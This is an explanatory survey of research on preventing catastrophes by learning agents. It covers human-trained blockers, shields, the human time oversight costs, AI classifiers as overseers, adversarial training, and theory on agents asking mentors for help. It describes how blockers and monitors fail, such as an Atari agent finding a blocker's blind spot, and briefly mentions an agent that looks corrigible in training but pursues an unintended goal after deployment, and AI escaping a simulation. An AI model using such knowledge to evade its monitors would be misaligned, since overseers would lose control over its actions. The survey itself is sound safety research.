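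Prakash and colleagues made a blocker more accurate by changing the source of its training data. They had a second agent begin by planning with a learned model of the gridworld, and trained the blocker on the moves this agent proposed. With 2,000 steps of data, the blocker made no errors on held-out examples, while one trained on the model-free agent's moves was right on 86 per cent. They attributed the improvement to a better spread of situations in the data. The second agent had 7 catastrophes in the first gridworld and 22 in the second, compared with 49 and 100 without a blocker.

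Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested how much HIRL depends on local avoidability. They built two versions of a task in which the agent steers a puck to a target without entering a forbidden area. In the first, the puck could stop within one step. In the second, it had weak brakes and needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed. HIRL prevented catastrophes in the first version but not in the second. It also failed in three other tasks, one with a robot arm and two with a four-legged walker.

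The comparison was somewhat unfair to HIRL. The human labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe, so the blocker had no examples to teach it to intervene earlier. An overseer using the safety margin Evans had suggested would have started blocking while the puck could still stop. Xu and colleagues gave their system the same labels but added a learned model of the environment. Before each move, the system uses this model to predict several steps ahead and checks the predicted states with the blocker. This brought catastrophes close to zero in both versions of the puck task, though someone still has to choose how far ahead the system looks.

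Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) found a similar division in a broader study, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. They wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 Atari games and checked whether well-trained agents followed them. There were 24 rules that every agent broke and only four that every agent followed. Higher-scoring agents tended to be safer, but none reliably followed even half the rules. The agents had been trained only for score, so the results show how much a blocker would have to correct.

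Giacobbe and colleagues called a rule "shallow" if an agent could always avoid breaking it by acting differently within the last ten frames. For example, the rule against overheating the gun in Assault is shallow because the player can stop firing. Shallowness is close to local avoidability. They added a shield that runs the game's own program forward five steps and rejects any action that leads inevitably to a violation. With the shield, both agents they tested followed all the shallow rules without further training.

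This shield looks ahead by running the game's own program, so it has no learned detector for an agent to get past. Looking further ahead takes more computation. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so five steps can involve almost 1.9 million sequences, although the shield rarely has to check them all. In Bowling, an agent that misses every pin made the throw hundreds of frames earlier, and the shield can't look that far ahead. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaced the game's program with a learned model, which makes the approach usable in more settings but loses the strict guarantee.

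In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that in many domains a blocker might not be able to take over fully from the human, because an agent may not try some actions or meet some situations until late in training. Someone would then have to keep watching, or the system would have to detect new situations and call the human back.

In recent robotics research, *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a similar learned system that decides when to interrupt a robot, what the robot should do instead and when to return control. Unlike the HIRL blocker, it keeps learning alongside the robot, and a human can still take over if it fails. It is also meant to do more than prevent accidents. An earlier version, *UniIntervene* (2026), found that the main problem in training robots with human help was slow, unproductive exploration, and that catastrophic failure was a lesser one.

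## How much human time does a blocker need?

In the HIRL experiments, an overseer watched each new agent for about four and a half hours before the blocker took over. Overseeing an agent that rarely attempted a catastrophe would have taken months, and overseeing one in a game with dangers far from its starting point could have taken years. Saunders and colleagues estimated these times with a simple formula and concluded that HIRL, as they had built it, would not scale to other Atari games. Later researchers reduced the time, and some replaced the overseer with another AI model.

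### The cost formula

An overseer has to keep watching until the blocker has enough examples to learn from. The total time, C, is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the average time the overseer takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the overseer sees for each catastrophic one.

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation (t), there were 166 observations for every example of a catastrophe (ρ), and the blocker needed 120 examples (N). Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, in which the overseer judged some 20,000 observations. The blocker needed few examples because the forbidden zone was a simple catastrophe. The examples also came quickly, about one every two minutes, because the untrained agent kept heading for the zone.

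After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone and attempted to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues considered the case of an overseer who started with an agent like this, perhaps one that had already trained in a similar environment. At 0.8 seconds per observation, the overseer would have had to watch for 22 hours to see each catastrophic example, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break.

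Training a blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer. The blocker is still needed, because an agent that attempts one catastrophe per 100,000 frames will attempt ten per million, and its caution might not carry over from its old environment to the new one. Agents that learn faster can also increase the human time required, since they learn sooner from HIRL's penalty to stop attempting catastrophes.

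### Dangers that appear late

A blocker also needs to see different kinds of catastrophic examples, which the formula does not account for. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through many rooms, some with ledges. Saunders and colleagues supposed that walking off a ledge to one's death was a catastrophe. They estimated that the agents of the time might take 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee that many frames.

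At the Pong overseer's pace of 0.8 seconds per frame, the task would take 926 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues also give 0.1 seconds as the minimum time a person needs to process an observation, which would reduce the total to 116 days. At that speed, "at least a year" is too high for someone who watches around the clock, but about right for someone who works eight hours a day.

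| Case | Seconds per observation | Observations | Continuous watching | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 | 20,000 | 4.4 hours | Less than 1 |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the zone | 0.8 | 12 million | 110 days | 330 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, at the Pong pace | 0.8 | 100 million | 926 days | 2,780 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, at the fastest pace | 0.1 | 100 million | 116 days | 350 |

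Watching the Road Runner agent until it reached Level 2 would have taken the human overseer orders of magnitude more time.

The environment also has to run slowly enough for the overseer to react. A researcher can slow down a video game, but not a car skidding towards a wall. Even in software, Saunders and colleagues warned that slowing the environment might make the agent learn too slowly for HIRL to work.

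### Bringing catastrophes forward

One way to save time is to make the agent attempt catastrophes more often. Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that explore aggressively at first, or that have practised seeking out catastrophes in a simulation. This is less reckless than it sounds, because the overseer has to stop the same number of attempts either way. If a blocker needs 120 examples, the agent has to attempt 120 catastrophes, whether over four hours or four months.

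In Space Invaders, the researchers got a similar effect by changing where the agent started. They estimated that the labelling would have taken 70 hours without this change, instead of the usual four and a half.

Xu and colleagues used the same method in 2021 when they trained blockers for their simulated puck, robot arm and four-legged walker. They sometimes started the agent near an obstacle. They also withheld the penalty for catastrophes while the human was labelling, so that the agent would not learn to avoid them. The puck and arm tasks took about three hours of oversight, and the walker tasks about five.

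These times also depended on very quick labelling, at about 0.1 seconds per observation. At the pace of the Pong labelling, three hours of work would have taken 24. The human could label this fast because they only had to judge whether the agent had reached the obstacle or forbidden area. But such labels don't teach a blocker to act early. Xu and colleagues suggested that using existing records of accidents could further reduce the labelling needed.

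Choosing where an agent starts is easy in a simulation, but few people would start training a real car next to a pedestrian. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) searched for danger in a learned simulator instead. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring a 3D arena, with instructions to avoid its unsafe parts, such as cliff edges. A neural network learned from about 10 million frames of this play to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions.

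The system then generated imagined clips, and people rated each moment by drawing a curve that dropped below zero near danger. After a first round with random actions, the system produced clips that its current reward model scored very high or very low, which helped expose the model's mistakes. The rating took 10 hours in total. In the cliff environment, the method had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the agent collected two of the three apples on average.

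Most of the remaining unsafe events were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained such a mistake and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before. This result supports Saunders and colleagues' hope that model-based agents could learn about dangers from safe experience. But people still had to recognise the danger in the imagined clips, and the process took 170 hours for a single small arena.

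### Getting more from each label

A blocker can also learn from fewer examples if they are better chosen. Prakash and colleagues had a human oversee only the first 1,000 steps of training, which would take about 13 minutes at the Pong pace. On the island gridworld, they compared blockers trained on the moves of an agent that planned with a learned model with blockers trained on the moves of a model-free agent.

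| Labelled steps | Blocker accuracy, planning agent's moves | Blocker accuracy, model-free agent's moves |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% |

Blockers trained on the planning agent's moves reached about the same accuracy with half as many labels. Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives, since all of these blockers caught at least 92 per cent of catastrophic moves. For example, the blocker trained on 500 labelled moves from the model-free agent caught 98 per cent of catastrophic moves, but nearly half the moves it flagged were safe.

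With 1,000 steps of oversight in each case, the full system, which combined better examples with a planning agent, had over 85 per cent fewer catastrophes in both gridworlds than a model-free agent and its blocker. Both environments are tiny, however, and the fire gridworld has only 16 squares.

Saunders and colleagues also proposed asking overseers to explain why an action was catastrophic. Each label would take longer, but the blocker might need fewer of them. If an overseer blocks a car from turning without giving a reason, the problem could be a pothole, the grass or an oncoming car, and the blocker may need many more examples to learn which.

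Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested explanations of human preferences in a racing game. They considered continuous oversight too burdensome, so in their method a person drives for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, where crashing is harmless. The person then picks the better clip from each of several pairs of short clips of these drives and gives a reason, such as a collision or driving on the grass.

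The reason determines how strongly the choice counts in training. In one possible scheme, a clip scores 1 if the alternative was unsafe, but only 0.75 if the clip was simply faster. If a clip shows several dangers, only the most serious one counts. In tests with real users, training with these reasons could make the car safer or more careful about a particular hazard, but it sometimes reduced performance or other kinds of safety.

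This method replaces frame-by-frame watching with a short session at a computer, but it has drawbacks. The simulator for the harder version of the game took 42 hours to train on a computing cluster. It also needs recordings of earlier driving that include failures or staged accidents. Users choose reasons from a list written in advance, so they can't name a danger the designers did not think of.

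### Asking for help only when it matters

An overseer wastes much of their time watching when nothing can go wrong. Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the human take a break while the agent is far from danger or in a region where the blocker is already reliable. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human could return whenever the agent was about to enter a new room. In some environments, the system could delay an unfamiliar action until the human could judge it.

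The difficulty is that the system has to recognise every moment when it needs help. If it fails to call the human before a new kind of catastrophe, and the blocker doesn't stop the action either, nobody will. (Later theoretical work examines how rarely a learner can ask and still stay safe.)

By 2020, Saunders preferred to avoid constant human watching. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, he said it would be better to train the blocker before the agent's training began, or to have the AI detect new situations and ask for feedback only then. He noted that even a self-driving car's safety driver can struggle to notice a problem and intervene in time. But he thought HIRL illustrated the useful principle that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

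*The Oversight Game* (2025) trained one language model, the agent, to choose between going ahead and asking for oversight, and another, the overseer, to decide whether to step in. A penalty for unnecessary oversight encouraged both models to reserve it for risky situations. In all ten successful training runs, the agent asked in at least 97.9 per cent of risky states. In safe states, the rates of asking and stepping in started at 40 to 50 per cent and usually fell below 10 per cent.

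If safe states are common, this would save most of the overseer's time. But asking the overseer in 97.9 per cent of risky states could still mean missing 21 in every 1,000, which falls short of the requirement Saunders and colleagues set.

### Less human help for robots

Several robotics groups have recently tried to reduce how often a person must take control during training. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an operator pressed a pedal to take control of a robot hand. The system learned to predict the next press, much as a blocker learns to predict an intervention, and steered the robot away from states where a press was likely. In a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8 per cent of steps near the end of training, compared with 11.3 per cent for a similar system without this prediction. Each result came from one training run with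 one operator.

Other groups automated the takeover itself. With *UniIntervene*, a system built on a vision-language model, humans controlled 14.6 per cent of the robot's steps instead of 34.3 per cent. A later version, *UniIntervene++*, reduced the share to 0.77 per cent across five tasks, compared with 54 per cent for a method in which a person made the corrections. Automated controllers were in charge for another 55 per cent of the steps, so the robot still needed frequent help. The remaining human takeovers mostly came early in training, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states.

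A method can save less human time in other researchers' tests than its own paper reports. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argued that constant vigilance limits how much training people can supervise, and presented a system meant to work without a human in the loop. When *UniIntervene++* tested that system on its own tasks, a person still had to control 14 per cent of the steps on average, and 34 per cent for towel folding.

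These percentages count only the time a person spends controlling the robot, while the HIRL formula counts all the time spent watching. An operator who takes over for 1 per cent of an hour may still have to watch for the whole hour. Faster learning, which Saunders and colleagues had also recommended, reduced the watching time. Each *UniIntervene++* task took between 29 and 131 minutes of training, so a person could watch all of it in less time than the Pong overseer spent. A fast learner provides few examples of danger for training a blocker, but this matters less when the operator can stay until training ends.

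### AI models as overseers

Nobody has to label examples of danger if a general-purpose AI model can already recognise it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. While a simulated car learned to drive, CLIP compared the view with phrases describing desirable and undesirable driving. The system used these scores to adjust the training signals but did not block any actions.

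The share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent in the hardest setting, which had dense traffic and a large map, but rose from 14 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest. Some of the improvement in the hardest setting may have come from cars that barely drove. In a separate racing environment, Tetteh and Fleming checked CLIP's scores over the 40 steps before each collision and found no sign that the scores predicted it. A blocker based on these scores would have had no warning to act on. CLIP dates from 2021, so this is weak evidence about what newer models could do.

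Language models check software agents more directly. In *OSGuard* (2026), a model receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unsafe or unrelated to the task. When it blocks an action, it briefly explains why, and the agent can try again a limited number of times. If the model approves none of the attempts, the task ends. Stopping is often possible in a computer task, whereas the HIRL blocker for Road Runner always had to let some action through.

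Anthropic has made a similar change in Claude Code, its programming agent, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who see many requests stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests. An AI classifier now checks the actions instead on most of Anthropic's plans.

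Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people were careless. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, researchers disguised a dangerous command as a routine request. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the classifier. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught it only about 5 per cent of the time.

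The classifier would still fail the strict standard, since it missed about one dangerous command in nine. The study also casts doubt on an assumption behind HIRL's formula for human time, that the overseer judges the last observation as reliably as the first. The Pong overseer saw a catastrophic action about every two minutes. With an agent that already avoided the zone, one would occur every 22 hours, and a tired overseer could easily let it through.

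## Can a learner avoid catastrophes it has never seen?

A learner can avoid an unfamiliar catastrophe only if it has information about the danger from a source other than its own accidents. Since 2016, theorists have proposed sources such as a judge who can assess imaginary disasters, a rough guess about where catastrophes lie, and a mentor the agent can ask for help. Several of these proposals have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees depend on assumptions that would be hard to meet with a real robot.

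### Why novelty is hard

A blocker uses labelled examples to learn which actions are catastrophic, and it has none for an unfamiliar catastrophe. Suppose an overseer has taught a mopping robot's blocker to keep wet mops away from electrical outlets, and the robot then enters a room where an open tin of paint thinner stands beside a heater. The training data had no examples like this scene, so the blocker's score depends on whatever the picture happens to share with outlets and clean floors. More pictures of outlets would not make the score more reliable.

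The agent's own learning makes this worse. The overseer labels the agent's actions early in training, but the blocker later has to judge a more skilled agent in situations it hadn't reached before. The resulting distribution shift continues for as long as the agent keeps improving. If the reward favours a catastrophe, as it did in Road Runner, training also steers the agent towards catastrophes the blocker misses.

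Even with familiar dangers, a low miss rate is hard to confirm. Under the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, after n successes and no failures. A blocker that catches all 120 catastrophic actions in a test could still miss one in 40.

To bring that limit down to one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 catastrophic actions without a miss. Collecting them at the Pong overseer's pace would take 46 days of continuous watching. With an agent that already avoided the forbidden zone, it would take 76 years. The rule also assumes that later catastrophes come from the same mix of situations as the test, an assumption that fails for a new kind of catastrophe.

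The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses how to estimate the probability that an AI system will produce a catastrophic output on a given distribution of inputs. In the setting it considers, a catastrophe detector can check the system's outputs during training but takes too many resources to run in everyday use. Even a good estimate would apply only to that distribution of inputs.

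### A judge for imaginary disasters

Christiano thought that learners could avoid catastrophes under much weaker statistical assumptions than usual with help from what he called a catastrophe oracle. In his model in *Learning with catastrophes*, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a record of its observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the designers can show any record to the oracle, perhaps a quality analyst, who decides whether it is catastrophic.

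The oracle can judge records of imaginary episodes as well as real ones. For example, someone could write out a drive in which a car speeds down a residential street and hits a pedestrian. Training can therefore begin before the agent has taken any real actions. During a real episode, however, there is no time to consult the oracle, and the method has failed if even one real episode produces a catastrophic record.

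Christiano wanted the oracle to call a record catastrophic only if the agent had made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that people have a right to expect it to handle. Under the first condition, a record of a car driving carefully until a tree falls on it would not count as catastrophic. The second condition excludes absurd tests, such as a street that turns into a lake between two camera frames.

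He also assumed that some policies never produce a catastrophic record, whatever the environment does. The learner only has to match the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

With unlimited access to the oracle, Christiano could "harden" any learner before each real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and collect the records.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophic record, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

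The agent enters the real episode only when the search finds nothing. The loop ends if the learner is competent. The number of catastrophic records the learner needs is at most the time required to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

Suppose a version of the maze game Pac-Man contains a deadly ghost whose appearance the learner doesn't know beforehand. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to touch the ghost to find out which ghost is deadly. A hardened agent would first go through imaginary mazes with ghosts of every colour and shape, and would learn which one is deadly from the oracle, which would mark the records in which the agent touched it.

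The search in step 1 grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If an episode has 20 steps and the environment can respond in ten ways at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of responses. A computer checking a billion sequences per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

### Replacing the search with an adversary

Christiano replaced the search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. Before each real episode, the agent and the adversary play games in which they take turns, the agent choosing actions and the adversary choosing what the agent observes. If the record of a game is catastrophic, the adversary receives a reward of +1, the agent receives −1, and both train on the record. Otherwise, the adversary receives −1. The agent moves on to a real episode after a set number of consecutive games without a catastrophe.

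In Pac-Man, an adversary might discover that the agent avoids a red ghost in open corridors but runs into it at corners, and would then keep sending red ghosts round corners. This takes much less work than trying every maze, but the argument for safety is weaker because it assumes that if the adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. A hundred games in a row without a catastrophe would be evidence that this adversary can't cause one, but a cleverer adversary still might.

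People can also play the adversary, as a "red team" that looks for a system's weaknesses. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tried this on a different kind of detector, a classifier that filtered a language model's story continuations and was meant to block every one in which someone was injured. Human adversaries, helped by a software tool, looked for the kind of blind spot that the Road Runner agent had found by accident, and the failures they found became training examples.

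Christiano himself saw serious problems with adversarial training and did not think it could work alone. During training, a red team can't feasibly construct some inputs that an agent might well receive later, such as a message digitally signed with a secret key the team doesn't have.

### Foreseeable catastrophes, or all of them?

When the post reappeared on the forum LessWrong in 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that some policies are never catastrophic. He pointed out that if the oracle judges only outcomes, there is an environment that produces the catastrophic outcome whatever the agent does. Either the model has to limit what the environment can do, or the oracle has to judge the agent's decisions.

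Another commenter, Moehn, answered that the post already covers this, since the oracle sees actions as well as observations and can blame the agent only for a bad decision. Shah said he knew that, but was asking what would have to be true of a real oracle. He guessed that it would have to decide whether the agent's actions would knowably cause harm. In that case the method prevents only catastrophes that someone could have foreseen, which is less than the post appears to promise.

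Moehn saw a reason to accept the narrower aim, since an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort predicting and guarding against them, and would neglect its task. The two eventually agreed that the post should have stated this requirement on the oracle. The requirement matters a good deal for unfamiliar dangers, because the less familiar a danger is, the harder it is to say what the agent should have known.

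Shah also doubted that designers needed to train against catastrophes explicitly, because a corrigible agent, one that accepts and supports human correction, would probably know enough to avoid them even if it were not very capable. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, replied that such training may be necessary to make an agent corrigible. Without it, Dai argued, designers could end up with an agent that looks corrigible in training but pursues an unintended goal after deployment, a point Shah accepted.

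### Proofs and transparency

By 2018, Christiano was describing adversarial training as one of three approaches that might have to work together. He illustrated its weakness with an imaginary search in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 25th would take just over a year, and each later failure would take twice as long as the last. Since the world is far more complex than any training procedure, it will contain kinds of failure that the search never finds.

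Verification, the second approach, looks for a proof that no input makes the system misbehave. Such proofs are difficult for large networks, and they require a precise definition of misbehaviour, which nobody has for "catastrophe" in general. Christiano suggested training a slow but reliable model of the overseer and using its outputs as the definition. The model can be slow because it is used only in the proof, whereas a blocker has to respond within a fraction of a second. The proof would be only as trustworthy as the model of the overseer.

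Transparency means examining a network's inner workings to learn when it would fail. Christiano was most hopeful about using it to find malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to a goal nobody intended. He reasoned that training makes a network intelligent only in the parts that do something on the training data, so whatever produces a malign failure must already be active on that data, where researchers could find it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a blocker that fails because it hasn't learned about paint thinner. That failure requires no intelligence, and the network may show no sign of it until it encounters paint thinner.

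One reader objected that an adversary has to find every way an agent could fail, since missing even one could allow a catastrophe, and that it is hard to see how anyone could argue convincingly that the search was complete. The same reader expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than ordinary training. Christiano was less sure, and replied that verification might not add much if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task itself takes up most of the network's capacity. He thought that failure to solve the problem would call into question whether anyone could align machine learning systems at all.

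### A guess with a grain of truth

The hardening procedure has no information about where to look. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, calculates how much a rough guess would help. It uses a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees how well each choice does. Each arm in this case is a complete policy.

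The learner first has an exploration phase, when catastrophes do no harm because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers merely evaluate the choices. It must then settle on one policy for real use. For policy i and situation x, let R(x, i) be the reward, which is at most b, and C(x, i) the risk of catastrophe. The learner wants to maximise the average of

M(x, i) = R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ,

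where τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe cancels one unit of reward.

The obvious method is to try each policy on situations drawn at random from those it will meet in use. To find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, a standard algorithm choosing among K policies needs a number of samples of the order of

K (b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / ε².

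The term 1/τ makes this very large, because dangerous situations are so rare that the learner has to wait a long time to see any.

Taylor's idea was to draw situations from a guess about where each policy goes wrong. Let q(x) be the true probability that, when a given policy causes a catastrophe, it does so in situation x, and let q̂(x) be the learner's guess. The guess contains a "grain of truth" if, for some known constant a,

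q̂(x) ≥ q(x)/a for every x.

Suppose the deadly ghost in Pac-Man could have any of 100 appearances and the learner spreads its guess evenly over them. The learner gives the right appearance a hundredth of the full weight, so a is 100. The guess still qualifies, even though it may be wrong 99 times out of 100. But if the real ghost has a 101st appearance that the learner never considered, no value of a is large enough.

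Because the learner now sees suspected dangers much more often than it would in real use, it has to scale each penalty down to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of meeting x in real use, it multiplies the penalty by p(x)/q̂(x). It also caps the scaled penalty at a(ε + b). The number of samples becomes of the order of

K (b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ) / ε²,

and the risk tolerance has disappeared. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 100 and τ at one in a million, the squared term falls from about a trillion to about 12,000, so the learner needs roughly 80 million times fewer samples. (The post states the speed-up without the square that its own two formulas imply.)

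Capping the penalties can't make a bad policy look good here. Because of the grain of truth, a scaled penalty is at most *a* times the policy's true average penalty, and it can reach the cap only if that average is at least ε + *b*. Reward never exceeds *b*, so a policy whose average penalty is above ε + *b* has a payoff below −ε. The post assumes that at least one policy carries no risk, and that policy's payoff is at least zero. The dangerous policy is therefore more than ε worse than the best, and its capped payoff is still low enough to rule it out.

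A commenter on *Online Learning 2* thought the learner could do about as well by repeatedly testing a policy on situations drawn from the guess. According to the reply, the squared dependence on a was indeed almost certainly unnecessary, but the important point was that the cost now depends on the quality of the guess rather than the rarity of the catastrophe.

The post acknowledges that this approach has demanding requirements. The learner needs a guess with a grain of truth for every policy in every situation, which may be very hard to find. It must also know what mix of situations it will meet in use. The exploration phase has to be harmless too, which it would not be if an AI system could escape from its simulation.

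A sequel, *Online Learning 3*, removes the separate exploration phase and replaces the fixed mix of situations with an opponent who chooses the rewards and risks at every step. The learner picks an arm and, with some probability, uses the step to check it. If it checks, it sees the reward and the risk but receives no payoff; otherwise it receives a payoff that it does not see. With suitable settings, both the number of checking steps and the regret, meaning the payoff lost relative to the best single arm, grow no faster than T^(5/6) over T steps. Neither bound depends on the risk tolerance, even one as small as 10⁻²⁰. Leaving constants aside, a learner would check 10 per cent of a million steps and 1 per cent of a trillion.

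But the learner has to know in advance roughly how often to check each arm at each step. These rates must never be too low, and their total must be at most a constant multiple of the ideal total. Since the ideal is to check every time the risk is high, the learner already needs something close to a catastrophe detector with no false negatives. The guarantee also relies on an arm that is always safe. According to the post, many AI systems can avoid catastrophes by doing nothing, but a self-driving car can't.

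### Asking an adviser about traps

A learner with no simulator and no guess about what would be catastrophic can still ask someone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves how well this can work when some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy calls these mistakes traps, meaning states that permanently limit the agent's reward once it enters them.

The simplest example has two actions. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 each time, and action b sends the agent to a state where it never earns anything again. In another world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely find out, and any algorithm does badly in at least one. Standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment resets after each episode. Kosoy observed that many algorithms whose guarantees rest on such assumptions eventually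 enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

In Kosoy's scheme, the agent can delegate any action to an adviser, then watch what the adviser does and what follows. The adviser has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes the best long-term action with a probability above some minimum ε. It doesn't have to be good at the task. An adviser that chooses at random among the safe actions would qualify, and the agent can learn to do much better.

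The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes a possible world together with the adviser's behaviour in it. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it currently seems, and follow the best policy for that world for a while.
2. Before each action, check whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take it. If so, delegate.
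3. Update the hypotheses after every step, and drop any that have become too unlikely.

In the example with two actions, suppose the agent picks the hypothesis that a is good. Under the other hypothesis, a sane adviser would never take a, so the agent delegates. The adviser takes a, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent can act alone from then on. It has learned about the trap only from what a sane adviser is willing to do, without anyone falling into it.

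The guarantee depends on the horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to an agent with discount factor γ. The share of reward the agent loses is at most proportional to 1/h^(1/4), and with high probability it delegates at most on the order of h^(1/4) times. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on delegations rises only tenfold and the limit on the share of reward lost falls to a tenth.

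The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, though, and the true world must be among the hypotheses. It therefore doesn't cover a danger that none of them includes. The upper limit on lost reward also grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so considering a hundred times as many raises the limit about a thousandfold.

*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* also warns that a sane adviser may have to be nearly perfect if a catastrophe is already looming. Suppose a building has a gas leak that could ignite at any moment. Every minute of delay adds to the chance of permanent loss, so an adviser who stops to think, or takes the second-best route to the valve, breaks the rule against losing long-term value.

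### When no situation occurs twice

A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image again, so it can't work through a finite list of states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assumed that advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in situation x, and let m(x) be what the mentor would do there. Their assumption, local generalization, is that

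|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If L is 0.1 per metre, following advice the mentor gave half a metre away changes the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most five percentage points.

The agent's chance of getting through T steps safely is the product of its chances at each step. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's, and the goal is to bring it to zero as T grows. This is stricter than the goal in most learning theory, which only requires the average loss per step to approach zero and would therefore permit any number of catastrophes if they became less frequent. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help must also fall towards zero. The agent never observes μ, since people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

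This is impossible in general. For any algorithm that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, there are problems in which the mentor is safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so advice about one section gives no information about the others. Because the sections are narrow, local generalization keeps the risk from any single mistake tiny. But the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked for help, and the risk from its mistakes accumulates.

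With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions to the mentor and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. The agent is wrong in about half of them, which affects roughly 450,000 steps. The risk at each of those steps averages only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows in advance and could learn if mistakes were harmless. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that can't be too concentrated in a few places. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of decisions the policies in a class can produce.

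The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard method for weighting candidate policies, with a check for unfamiliarity. Hedge reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor. The agent asks the mentor for help at random moments to supply Hedge with data, and otherwise uses Hedge to select a proposed action. If the mentor has never recommended that action in a situation close enough to the current one, the agent asks before acting.

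Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the check limits the loss from each one. When n numbers describe a situation, the agent makes at most about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes in T steps, and each causes a loss of at most about L × T^(−2/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on the total loss therefore shrinks as T grows. For n = 1 and a million steps, the bounds are 100 mistakes and a loss of L/10,000 from each, or L/100 in total.

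The number of questions falls much more slowly. It is at most of the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again without constants and logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 13% |
| 10 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |

These are upper limits, and an agent might ask less often in practice. But the HIRL blocker's input was an image of 25,200 numbers, and with an input that large, the guarantee would allow the agent to ask almost all the time. A compact description of the image would help, provided similar descriptions require similar actions.

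Local generalization also excludes dangers that begin abruptly. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do that while asking the mentor few questions. They also measured the agent only against its mentor. They suggested that it may be better not to use AI for a job where no mentor is almost always safe.

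### Doing the job as well

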